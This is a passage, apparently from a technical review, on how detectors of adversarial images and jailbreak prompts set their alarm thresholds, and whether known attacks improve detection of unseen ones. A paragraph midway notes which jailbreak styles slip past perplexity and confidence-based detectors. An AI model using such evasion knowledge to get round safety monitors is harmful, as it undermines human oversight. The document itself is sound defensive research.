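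More than one threshold can reach the minimum, as in the earlier example, where any threshold between 2 and 6 separates the known attacks from clean inputs. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) addresses the same ambiguity, which arises when new attacks fall in a region that known attacks never reach. Two rules can then perform equally well on the known attacks but very differently on the new ones. The paper therefore considers only rules that flag everything outside the range of clean data, which in the example means a threshold near 2.

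The argument also works with several caps at once, since the permitted thresholds are still all those above some lowest value. The detector in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors a stream of inputs and should raise an alarm when they start coming from an unfamiliar source. One cap limits alarms on streams from a single known source, and another limits alarms on streams that switch between known sources. The detector uses the lowest threshold on a preset grid that meets both caps. Inputs from known sources should not trigger an alarm here, so they play the role that clean inputs play elsewhere.

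### A tuned threshold that misses more unseen attacks

Suppose clean scores follow N(0,1), scores from a known attack follow N(4,1), and scores from an unseen attack follow N(1.5,1). Maximising balanced accuracy on the known attack gives a threshold of 4/2 = 2.0. Using only clean inputs and allowing a 5% false-positive rate gives 1.645.

| | Attack-tuned threshold (2.0) | Clean-only threshold (1.645) |
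| --- | --- | --- |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Detection, known attack | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Detection, unseen attack | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, known attack | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, unseen attack | 64.3% | 69.6% |

Tuning raises balanced accuracy by 0.7 points on the known attack but lowers it by 5.3 points on the unseen attack. A results table that listed only the known attack would show a misleading gain, meaning an improvement on the tuning attacks that disappears on unseen attacks or at an equal false-positive rate.

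The gain here fails both tests. An operator with a false-positive budget of 2.3% would get a threshold of 2.0 from clean inputs alone, with identical results on every attack, so using the labels only changed the budget. *Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting detection for each attack family at a strict false-positive budget, along with the false-positive rate observed on realistic benign traffic. Reporting those figures would have shown the difference in budgets.

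The tuned threshold may still be the better choice. With 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs, it reduces false alarms from about 5,000 to about 2,300. The detector misses one or two more attacks if they are all of the known kind, and 13 more if they are all of the unseen kind. An operator who treats a 5% false-alarm rate as an upper limit and would welcome fewer false alarms could reasonably accept missing one or two more attacks. But the operator can't tell from the known attack how likely the unseen kind is.

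### Tuning on a weak attack

Tuning on a known attack can also lower the threshold. If the known attack follows N(1,1), balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 from the clean-only value of 1.645 raises detection of this attack from 26% to 69% and balanced accuracy from 60% to 69%, but it also raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 31%.

This time the improvement carries over to the unseen attack at N(1.5,1), where detection rises from 44% to 84%. The detector catches more of everything because the threshold is lower, and a threshold set from clean data alone at a 31% false-positive rate would give the same result. The gain is therefore not evidence that tuning on the weak attack generalizes to other attacks. A test on unseen attacks can reveal this only if it compares thresholds at equal false-positive rates.

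With 100 known attacks among 100,000 inputs, the lower threshold catches 43 more attacks and adds almost 26,000 false alarms, or about 600 for each extra detection. That may be worthwhile if an alarm starts an automatic check that costs a fraction of a cent. Labels help with this decision because clean inputs can be used to count the extra false alarms but not the extra attacks caught.

### Several scores with one threshold each

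The proof assumes a single score. If a detector has several scores and raises an alarm when any of them exceeds its own threshold, as MagNet does, known attacks can improve how the budget is divided among them.

Suppose a detector has two independent scores, both N(0,1) on clean inputs. Attack A raises the mean of only the first score by 3, and attack B raises the mean of only the second by 3. The total false-positive budget is 5%.

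| Budget for score 1 | Budget for score 2 | Detection, attack A | Detection, attack B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 85% | 85% |
| 4% | 1% | 90% | 76% |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 91% | 49% |
| 5% | 0% | 91% | 5% |

If only attack A is known, tuning puts the whole false-positive budget on score 1. Detection of A rises from 85% to 91% at essentially the same false-positive rate, which could not happen with a single score. Detection of B falls to 5%, because inputs from B now raise an alarm only when they happen to exceed the threshold on score 1, as 5% of clean inputs do.

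As the last two rows show, keeping 0.1% of the budget for score 2 lowers detection of attack A by less than 0.2 points but raises detection of B from 5% to 49%. A builder who tunes on A alone sees only the small loss, so the best setting for A gives score 2 no budget at all. Requiring a minimum budget for every score would prevent this.

Such a detector also has an equivalent single score, the larger of s₁ − t₁ and s₂ − t₂. Changing the gap between the thresholds reorders the inputs, so the gap counts as a setting, like the per-cluster thresholds described earlier.

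Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, use a separate detector for each class. An image that the classifier labels "cat" goes to the cat detector, and each detector could have its own threshold. They use one common threshold in their experiments but say that in practice each should be chosen by optimising a utility function. This gives known attacks a lot of influence over the thresholds. With ten equally common classes and an overall false-positive limit of 5%, the detectors could flag half of the clean images labelled "cat" and no other clean images. If every attack in the tuning set aimed at the label "cat", a utility function based on those attacks would favour thresholds that do this.

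### Attacks that score lower than clean inputs

Some attacks look more normal than ordinary inputs. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes a detector that uses a language model's low confidence in the first token of its answer as a sign of a jailbreak. Jailbreak prompts optimised automatically by AutoDAN were hard to detect on some models because they produced higher confidence than benign prompts. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, has a similar weakness. It works well on machine-optimised gibberish, but hand-written jailbreaks are fluent and so have low perplexity.

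If clean scores are N(0,1) and such an attack scores N(−1.5,1), the clean-only 5% threshold catches 0.08% of the attack, while flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5%. No permitted threshold does better, since the proof above still applies. Tuning on the attack makes balanced accuracy worse if the builder applies the m/2 formula without checking the sign of m. Here m = −1.5, so the formula gives −0.75, the threshold with the lowest balanced accuracy (23%). The best threshold flags everything or nothing, which gives 50%.

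A two-sided alarm can catch these attacks. With half of the 5% budget in each tail, it flags scores below −1.96 and above 1.96, and detects 32% of attacks whose scores follow either N(1.5,1) or N(−1.5,1). The one-sided alarm detects 44% of the first kind and almost none of the second. The operator can set both limits from clean inputs alone. Labels could help divide the budget between the tails, but with the same danger as for two scores. If every known attack scores high, the operator would put the whole budget in the upper tail.

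Kalan and Kpotufe give a general condition under which different attacks have the same best rule, even if the rule can flag any set of scores. For a given budget, the best rule flags the scores with the highest likelihood ratios, so attacks that rank scores in the same order by likelihood ratio share a best rule at every budget. Normally distributed attacks with the same spread as clean inputs meet this condition if they shift the mean in the same direction, whatever the size of the shift. A known attack at N(4,1) therefore leads to the same 5% rule as an unseen one at N(1.5,1), although their best thresholds under balanced accuracy differ.

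The agreement fails when the attack scores and clean scores differ in spread. Suppose the known attack has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so its scores are more concentrated than clean scores. The best 5% rule flags only scores between about 1.58 and 2.43. It catches 41% of this attack, compared with 39% for the ordinary threshold of 1.645. On an attack at N(4,1), however, detection drops from 99% to 5%, because most of the scores are above the band. The MML jailbreaks discussed earlier are a real example of a narrow attack. An alarm for the band of scores they occupy would catch all of them, but it would also flag any clean inputs in that band and would miss more extreme attacks unless a second alarm covered higher scores.

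In *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) propose a method for cases where a few examples of the new attack are available, which excludes completely unseen attacks. Its guarantees cover a range of differences between old and new attacks.

### A bound on the loss from one attack to another

For a fixed score, one number limits how much results can change between two attacks. Let G_A(u) be the share of attack A that scores u or less, and G_B(u) the same share for attack B. With threshold t the detector misses G_A(t) of attack A and G_B(t) of attack B, so

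|D_A(t) − D_B(t)| ≤ Δ, where Δ is the largest value of |G_A(u) − G_B(u)| over all u

Statisticians call Δ the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Balanced accuracy can change by at most Δ/2, because the false-positive rate is the same for both attacks.

The bound also applies to the choice of threshold. Suppose t is the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on attack A. Switching to attack B can lower t's balanced accuracy by at most Δ/2 and raise any other threshold's by at most Δ/2. Since no other threshold was better than t on A, none can be better on B by more than Δ.

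In the worked example with attacks at N(4,1) and N(1.5,1), Δ is 0.79. Detection at the tuned threshold of 2.0 falls by 67 points from the first attack to the second, within the limit of 79. The best threshold for the unseen attack is 0.75, which gives a balanced accuracy of 77.3%, 13 points higher than the tuned threshold gives. The bound allows a shortfall of 79 points, so it holds but is very loose here.

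A large Δ doesn't always mean lower detection. For a new attack at N(8,1), Δ is 0.95, yet detection at the same threshold rises from 97.7% to almost 100%. Detection falls only if the new attack has a larger share of scores below the threshold. The bound is most useful for comparing attack families after the fact, since computing Δ requires scores from both. For an unseen attack, Δ could be anything up to 1.

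### Two image detectors with thresholds from FGSM

Two papers on image classifiers set a threshold with examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack described at the start. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) trained a generative adversarial network on real images only. The network's generator produces images, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Santhanam and Grnarova found that the discriminator gave lower realness scores to adversarial images than to real ones, for five attacks on four datasets. They suggested using the average score of adversarial images from any one attack, "say FGSM", as a simple threshold. They argued that images from two attacks will receive similar scores if they lie in the same region.

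The average score of a known attack is a strict threshold. If the scores are symmetric around their mean, it misses half of that attack. In the worked example above, the threshold would be 4. The detector would catch 50% of the known attack and 0.6% of the unseen one, while flagging only 0.003% of clean inputs, far below a 5% budget. Santhanam and Grnarova mention the opposite extreme, a threshold at the score of the least suspicious attack image, but note that one outlier could distort it badly. They suggest a family of averages that lie between the two.

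Santhanam and Grnarova's own results cast doubt on the idea that any attack can be used to set the threshold. The discriminator tended to give more suspicious scores to attacks that did more damage to the classifier's accuracy. On all four datasets, FGSM did more damage than the virtual adversary method, another of the five attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, FGSM cut accuracy from 89% to 11%, while the virtual adversary method cut it to 50%. A threshold set at the average FGSM score would therefore probably miss more than half of the inputs made with the virtual adversary method. This is a guess, because Santhanam and Grnarova report the distributions of scores but no detection rate at the threshold.

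Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, make 1,000 copies of each image with small changes in style, such as a slightly different smile. A clean image usually keeps its label across these copies and an adversarial image usually does not, so the share of copies whose label changes can serve as an anomaly score. Their "Clean-Only" detector sets its threshold at a percentile of clean scores. At a setting meant to reject 0.01% of clean images, it caught 99.6% of handwritten digits altered by a strong optimisation-based attack, but it also rejected about 0.1% of clean digits, ten times the target. They had 2,000 clean images for setting thresholds, while the quantile rule requires at least 9,999 for a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

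In a later experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues test transfer between attacks. They keep the name "Clean-Only" but use FGSM examples to set the threshold, so it is attack-tuned in the sense used here. They then test on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps and keeps the total change within a cap. Detection falls from 99% on FGSM to 95% on PGD for handwritten digits, and from 90% to almost 85% for faces. They take this as evidence that the detector can handle unknown attacks.

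The score does seem to transfer well between these attacks, but PGD is closely related to FGSM. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the FGSM examples improved the threshold. Testing that would require comparing it with a clean-only threshold on the same PGD images at the same false-positive rate, and Wang and colleagues report only detection rates for this test. With the percentile threshold, they detected nearly 100% of adversarial digits and over 90% of adversarial faces for every attack they tried. These rates are higher than those for PGD with the FGSM-set threshold, but the two experiments used different attack strengths, so the difference may have nothing to do with the threshold.

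Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their 90th-percentile rule for clean scores to every detector, including their own. Some of the competing detectors did well on certain attack datasets but had F1 scores near zero on others. Because Liang and colleagues used no attack labels to set the thresholds, tuning to the wrong attacks can't explain the low scores.

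## An experiment comparing four kinds of tuning data

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) examines whether known attacks improve detection thresholds for image classifiers. It keeps the score fixed, changes only the tuning data, and tests every resulting threshold on the same images. The study uses small images and scores published between 2016 and 2020, but it is the most direct comparison available. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat used in the test. Without such examples, clean data did at least as well as a pool of other threats.

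### Four tuning sets and nine threats

The experiment uses three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. For each dataset, Dang and colleagues took two trained networks and paired each with four scores. These are the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, the classifier's highest class probability, an "energy" score that combines its raw outputs for all classes, and a check of whether an image's internal features fall inside boxes drawn around those of the training images. Each pairing of a network and a score is a "monitor", giving 24 in total.

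A "threat" in this study is anything that may make the classifier fail, so only three of the nine threats are attacks: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that flips the label. Three others are sets of images from classes the classifier does not know, and the last three are brightening, pixelation and blur. Each threat takes a turn as the target, meaning the one in the test set. The threshold comes from one of four tuning sets:

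| Tuning set | Clean images | Target threat | Eight other threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | half | none | none |
| Clean + target | half | half | none |
| Clean + others | half | none | all |
| Clean + target + others | half | half | all |

The test set always consists of the remaining half of the clean images and the remaining half of the target threat's examples. With 24 monitors and nine targets there are 216 cases, and each case needs one threshold for each of the four kinds of tuning data, so each tuning objective requires 864 thresholds.

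Unlike an attack detector, these monitors should reject any input the classifier gets wrong. They should reject a clean image that is misclassified and accept an attacked image that is still classified correctly. The detection rate here is therefore the share of misclassified inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that do.

Under this definition, even the clean tuning set contains examples of both kinds. One of the networks labels 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it mislabels about 400 of the 5,000 clean tuning images, and these take the place of attacks.

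### Why plain F1 rejected everything

Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds that maximised F1. In 116 of the 864 runs, the threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every image in the test set. They attribute this to the mix of errors and correct predictions in the tuning sets.

Let b be the share of errors in the tuning set. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). In the F1 condition from Lipton and colleagues, the odds of a correct prediction are (1 − b)/b, and TP/(TP + FP + FN) equals b when everything is rejected. The required likelihood ratio of errors to correct predictions is the product of these, 1 − b, so rejecting everything is the best policy whenever the ratio is at least 1 − b at every score.

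If 90% of the tuning images are errors, rejecting every image gives the highest F1 on the tuning set unless some scores are more than ten times as common among correct predictions as among errors. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.95 on that set, but 0.40 on a test set where only a quarter of the images are errors. Errors can easily make up most of the two sets that contain the other threats, because every prediction for an unknown class is wrong.

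Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first kept F1 but oversampled the rarer group, repeating its images until the ratio of errors to correct predictions was between 0.4 and 0.6. The second maximised the g-mean, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

Oversampling improved F1 on the test sets for both tuning sets with other threats (p = 3 × 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹³) and made no significant difference for the clean set (p = 0.9). It lowered F1 for the tuning set with clean images and the target (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁴). That set already had the same mix as the test set, so changing the mix could only move the threshold away from the right value.

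### Which tuning data worked best

Dang and colleagues ranked the four tuning sets within each of the 216 cases. They found significant differences using a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance, and then compared pairs with the Nemenyi test. Clean images with the target did best under both objectives. Adding the target made no significant difference when the tuning set already included the eight other threats.

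Of the remaining two options, clean data with other threats did better than clean data alone when the objective was F1 with oversampling, but worse when it was the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared clean data tuned for the g-mean with clean data and other threats tuned for F1. Clean data alone gave a better g-mean on the test sets (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, Wilcoxon signed-rank test), and the two did not differ significantly on F1 (p = 0.2). They conclude that someone who does not know which threats to expect should tune on clean data alone and maximise the g-mean.

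The g-mean comparison slightly favors clean data over the pooled threats, because only the clean-data threshold was tuned for g-mean. But the conclusion still holds, since clean data also gave better results when both thresholds were tuned for g-mean.

### FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10

Dang and colleagues give detailed figures for one case, in which the Mahalanobis score monitors a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the target is FGSM:

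| Objective | Tuning set | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | g-mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1, oversampled | Clean | 97.1% | 45.1% | 0.587 | 0.730 |
| F1, oversampled | Clean + target | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.636 | 0.787 |
| F1, oversampled | Clean + others | 93.7% | 35.1% | 0.629 | 0.780 |
| g-mean | Clean | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.636 | 0.787 |
| g-mean | Clean + target | 87.9% | 28.7% | 0.643 | 0.791 |
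| g-mean | Clean + others | 61.3% | 15.7% | 0.589 | 0.719 |

The AUROC is 0.848 in every row. Knowing the attack raises the g-mean from 0.787 to 0.791, with fewer false alarms but also fewer detections.

In this case, the comparison with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is between 0.787 and 0.780. The difference is small even though Dang and colleagues chose this case, one of 216, for its large variation between tuning sets and its agreement with their overall findings. They chose it from the cases with an AUROC above 0.8.

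The biggest loss comes from adding the other threats and maximising the g-mean, which cuts detection to 61.3%. Dang and colleagues attribute this to how the scores are distributed. Some threats make images look unusual without fooling the classifier, so the pool contains correct predictions with very high scores. Maximising the g-mean raises the threshold so that fewer of these are rejected. Other threats are almost invisible but cause errors, so the pool also contains errors with very low scores. Maximising F1 lowers the threshold so that more of these are caught, but neither change suits FGSM.

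Errors in the clean tuning set score closer to the correct predictions than FGSM errors do, which makes the threshold a little too low. Dang and colleagues think the effect is small here because FGSM images closely resemble the originals. Errors on clean data could be a worse substitute for an attack with much higher scores.

### Comparison with the 95% rule

Many papers on monitors set the threshold so that 95% of correct predictions pass, which is close to the clean-only quantile rule with a 5% budget. Dang and colleagues compared this rule with thresholds tuned for g-mean. On the clean tuning set, the tuned thresholds gave better F1 (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁶) and g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻²¹). They also caught more errors (p = 3 × 10⁻³⁷). That p-value is about the smallest possible for this test with 216 cases, so the tuned threshold must have caught more errors in nearly every case. The 95% rule had better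 precision and a lower false-positive rate.

The two methods allow different numbers of false alarms, so this comparison does not show that the 95% rule puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the FGSM case, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 15.7% catches 61.3% of errors. A threshold with a rate of 5% cannot catch more, so its g-mean is at most √(0.613 × 0.95) = 0.76. The tuned threshold reaches a g-mean of 0.787, but its false-positive rate is 31.9%, too high for an operator who can accept at most 5%.

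### What the tuning and test sets contain

The clean tuning set contains no attacks, but its images are labelled. The labels are needed to identify which predictions are errors, and without errors the g-mean that the tuning maximises cannot be computed. The experiment therefore supports a threshold tuned on errors on clean images more directly than one computed from clean scores alone. For a jailbreak detector, it is not obvious which benign prompts could serve as those errors.

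Failed attacks also complicate the results. The precision figures for the FGSM case imply that the classifier got about 25% of the test images wrong. If the test set contained as many attacked images as clean ones, FGSM fooled the classifier on only about 42% of the attacked images. The failed attacks count as correct predictions, so an alarm on one is a false positive. They would make up almost 40% of the correct predictions, so the 31.9% false-positive rate may be quite different from the rate on clean images.

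The pool of other threats is a poor model of a collection of known attacks, because when the target is an attack, only two of the eight other threats are attacks. A pool of attacks alone might have a narrower spread of scores and give a better threshold, and Dang and colleagues suggest testing such narrower groups. Their published tests combine all nine targets, but they also published their raw results, so others could check whether the 72 cases with an attack as the target follow the overall pattern.

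The sizes of the sets also matter. The tuning data that includes everything combines half of the target threat's images with all the images from eight other threats. If each threat has the same number of images, only one threat image in 17 comes from the target. Dang and colleagues say that the other threats dilute the target. Giving the target more weight would probably increase the effect of including it.

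Every test set draws its clean images from the same source as the tuning set, so the experiment does not cover changes in clean traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* shows that such changes can be a serious problem for language-model detectors. At the same threshold, one detector had false-positive rates of 12% to 32% in the baseline test and 50% to 72% in new domains. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled examples from the new domain lowered the average rate to between 22% and 31%. But after the same kind of correction, another detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when attacks made up 2% of the cases.

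### How strong the statistical evidence is

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between two methods by size, then compares the rank totals for the cases where each method did better. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives a formula that converts these totals into a test statistic. Applying the formula in reverse to p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 216 cases gives clean data about 75% of the total rank. Its advantage was therefore fairly consistent, but the p-value does not measure the size of that advantage in points.

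Demšar also assumes that the datasets in such a test are independent. The 216 cases reuse three image datasets and six networks, so their results are probably correlated, and the p-values overstate the evidence. In the extreme case of only three independent datasets, the two-sided p-value could not be below 0.25.

The finding that the target adds nothing to a pool of other threats relies on the Nemenyi test. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) advises against tests of this type because the result for two methods can depend on which other methods are compared. It also shows that such tests can miss real differences. With four tuning sets and 216 cases, two average ranks must differ by about 0.32 to count as significantly different. If two tuning sets were always next to each other in the ranking, one could win 65% of the cases without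 the difference reaching that threshold. The same difference would be significant in a test that simply counts wins and losses, so adding the target may have a small benefit that the Nemenyi test missed.

### Related work from 2026

No replication of the four-way comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Three of the four researchers returned to monitoring in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. One of its monitors measures brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. Dario and colleagues set the limits from quantiles of the training images, without threat examples, but they do not test other kinds of tuning data.

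The closest follow-up is *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tunes the settings of a score but not the alarm threshold. They hide some classes from a network during training, then use images from those classes as substitutes for unfamiliar inputs. They compare this with tuning on random noise or on FGSM images. All their test sets contain unfamiliar images but no attacks.

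Tuning a score with seven settings on hidden classes gave an average AUROC of 89.3% across six test sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 87.5% for tuning it on FGSM images. For a nearest-neighbour score with one setting, the AUROCs from the three tuning methods differed by less than 0.1 points on each test set. Mondal and colleagues suggest that scores with more settings can overfit to the noise or FGSM images used to tune them.

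## When known attacks shape the score itself

If the score and the maximum false-positive rate are fixed, the best threshold depends only on clean inputs. Known attacks can still affect detection if developers use them to change the score, because the new score ranks inputs in a different order. Experiments have found that this can sharply raise or lower detection of an unseen attack at the same false-positive rate.

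### Two layers and three attacks

Suppose a detector measures how unusual an input looks at two layers of a network and takes a weighted sum of the two measurements. On clean inputs, the measurements are independent and each follows N(0,1). A known attack, A, raises their means by 3 and 1. With enough examples of A and of clean inputs, logistic regression gives the layers weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

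Two unseen attacks then arrive. Attack B leaves most of its trace in the second layer, and attack C is a weaker version of A. The operator resets the threshold for each set of weights so that 5% of clean inputs raise an alarm:

| Attack | Shift, layer 1 | Shift, layer 2 | Detection, equal weights | Detection, weights fitted on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (known) | 3 | 1 | 88.2% | 93.5% |
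| B (unseen) | 1 | 3 | 88.2% | 60.0% |
| C (unseen) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 40.9% | 47.5% |

Fitting the weights to A also improves detection of C with no extra false alarms, so this gain would remain in a comparison at equal false-positive rates. But detection of B falls by 28 points. The builder can't tell from the clean inputs and the examples of A whether the next attack will be like B or like C. Some jailbreak detectors compare each prompt with a set of reference prompts, and changing that set can reorder inputs in a similar way.

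### The Mahalanobis detector

The detector of Lee and colleagues uses such a weighted sum. The builder passes the training images through the classifier and records the output of each block of layers, which is a grid of values for every channel. The builder then averages each grid to get one number per channel, so block ℓ turns an image x into a vector f_ℓ(x). The builder uses these vectors to compute a mean μ_ℓ,c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ_ℓ for all classes, and none of these steps requires attacks.

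To score a new image, the detector finds the closest class at each block:

d_ℓ(x) = min over c of (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The detector then alters the image slightly to reduce this distance:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d_ℓ(x))

This looks like an FGSM step, but it makes the image more normal instead of making the classifier more wrong. It helps if it separates clean images from abnormal ones more widely. Finally, the detector measures the distances again on the altered image and adds them up:

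s(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d_ℓ(x̂)

Known attacks determine the weights α_ℓ and the noise size ε. In their attack experiments, Lee and colleagues set aside 10% of the test images and combined them with attacked copies and copies containing random noise. They fitted the weights by logistic regression on this set, so a block that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. They chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2 by cross-validation within the same set.

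These few settings can greatly affect how much the detector catches. Lee and colleagues showed images of house numbers to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how many the detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate. It caught 54.5% using only the last set of features and no noise. Adding the noise step raised this to 92.3%, combining the layers without noise gave 91.5%, and doing both gave 96.4%. Moving the threshold could not have produced these gains, because the false-positive rate was fixed. However, they chose the settings using other images from the same house-number collection, so part of the gain may be specific to that collection.

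### Weights fitted on FGSM and tested on other attacks

Lee and colleagues also fitted the detector on FGSM alone and tested it on DeepFool and two other attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small label-changing alteration by slow numerical optimisation. In each cell below, the first number is the AUROC in percent after fitting on the tested attack itself, and the second is the AUROC after fitting on FGSM:

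| Network and images | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 83.4 / 83.4 | 87.3 / 88.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.2 / 98.3 | 77.6 / 75.6 | 87.1 / 86.2 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.3 / 99.1 | 95.1 / 93.5 | 97.0 / 97.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.6 / 98.9 | 91.6 / 78.1 | 95.8 / 93.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.9 / 96.4 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 91.8 / 91.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 97.2 / 95.4 | 95.7 / 72.2 | 92.2 / 86.7 |

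Fitting on FGSM lowered the unrounded AUROC in 16 of the 18 comparisons, usually only slightly. The average loss was 0.7 points on BIM, 1.4 on CW and 7.3 on DeepFool. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning on a simple attack is enough to detect more complex ones.

That summary fits most of the table, but the two large losses on DeepFool are serious. On SVHN with a ResNet, the chance that a clean image scores above a DeepFool image rose from 4% to 28%. The comparison also leaves out a score built without any attacks, such as one with equal weights, so it measures how much a builder loses by having examples of the wrong attack but doesn't show whether FGSM examples were better than none.

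Training on the wrong attack can even make a detector rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. The same experiment included an older detector that combines how densely training images surround the input in feature space with the classifier's highest class probability. On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, its AUROC on BIM was 97% after training on BIM but 3% after training on FGSM, so the FGSM-trained detector almost always scored clean images as more suspicious than BIM images. This happened even though BIM is just FGSM repeated in small steps. BIM is the stronger attack (it cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%, compared with 20% for FGSM), and it probably pushes images so far into the wrong class that they look typical of that class.

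### ODIN's settings on other sets of images

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested how well the settings of ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar images, carry over. ODIN scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability, and a low score is suspicious. It first alters the image slightly to raise that probability, then divides the classifier's raw outputs by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. With T = 1 and no alteration, the score is the classifier's ordinary highest probability, which needs no tuning.

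They tuned T and the size of the alteration on 1,000 images from one unfamiliar collection, then tested on the others. These are the detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Untuned | Tuned on TinyImageNet (cropped) | Tuned on LSUN (cropped) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSUN (cropped) | 60.7% | 86.2% | 91.9% |
| TinyImageNet (cropped) | 65.3% | 95.7% | 93.4% |
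| TinyImageNet (resized) | 59.3% | 92.5% | 85.1% |
| LSUN (resized) | 66.4% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| iSUN | 62.8% | 93.7% | 87.4% |

Tuning on any of five other collections, two of them pure random noise, gave the same results as tuning on cropped TinyImageNet. Only tuning on cropped LSUN images, which show small patches of scenes, led to a different setting, with no alteration. This setting improved results on LSUN patches and worsened them elsewhere, but even settings tuned on one collection and used on another caught far more than the untuned score. Liang, Li and Srikant conclude that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant.

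For CIFAR-10 this is nearly right, mostly because the same settings happened to work best on almost every collection. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 is a harder case because its best temperature was 1,000 for every set of photographs but 1 for both kinds of random noise. The transfer tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Tuning on attacks instead of unfamiliar images gave much worse results in an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, again at a 5% false-positive rate. ODIN caught 62.7% of the house numbers after tuning on similar images but only 12.2% after tuning on FGSM, below the 20.3% from the untuned probability. The Mahalanobis detector's rate fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Tuning on FGSM reduced detection much less in some of their other tests. For networks trained on house numbers, for example, the Mahalanobis detector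 still caught at least 94% of every unfamiliar collection.

### Attacks outside the original experiments

Later researchers tried the Mahalanobis detector on attacks that its designers had not used. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report these AUROCs, in percent, for CIFAR-10:

| Network | FGSM | BIM | CW | PGD | Least-likely class | Semantic |
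| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.8 | 76.0 | 92.1 | 84.4 |
| DenseNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 |

On both networks, the detector does worse on each of the last three attacks, which are new, than on any of the older three. The researchers used the best settings for each attack within the range the original paper explored, so this does not test how well weights transfer from one attack to another. They suggest that the range suits the original attacks and that new attacks need values outside it.

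The new attacks may be harder for this kind of score to detect. On the ResNet, the distance from a single layer with no noise already had an AUROC of only 56% to 64% on the three new attacks, compared with 75% to 87% on the three older ones. Tuning can't have caused that gap. The difference between BIM and PGD is still puzzling, since both repeat small FGSM-like steps. Unequal attack strengths may explain some of that difference.

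Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, trained three detectors on the fast gradient method, which in their set-up is the same as FGSM, and tested them on seven other attacks. Their own "transport" detector records how each residual block of a network changes an image's features, using the size of the change and one number about its direction. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to separate clean images from attacked ones using these numbers. The second detector uses Mahalanobis distances, and the third uses natural scene statistics, which are computed from the pixels themselves.

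The test sets contain equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. In this table for CIFAR-10, the first number is the accuracy in percent after training on the tested attack and the second is the accuracy after training on the fast gradient method:

| Tested attack | Transport | Mahalanobis | Scene statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-PGD | 94.1 / 89.3 | 82.1 / 77.3 | 94.3 / 92.1 |
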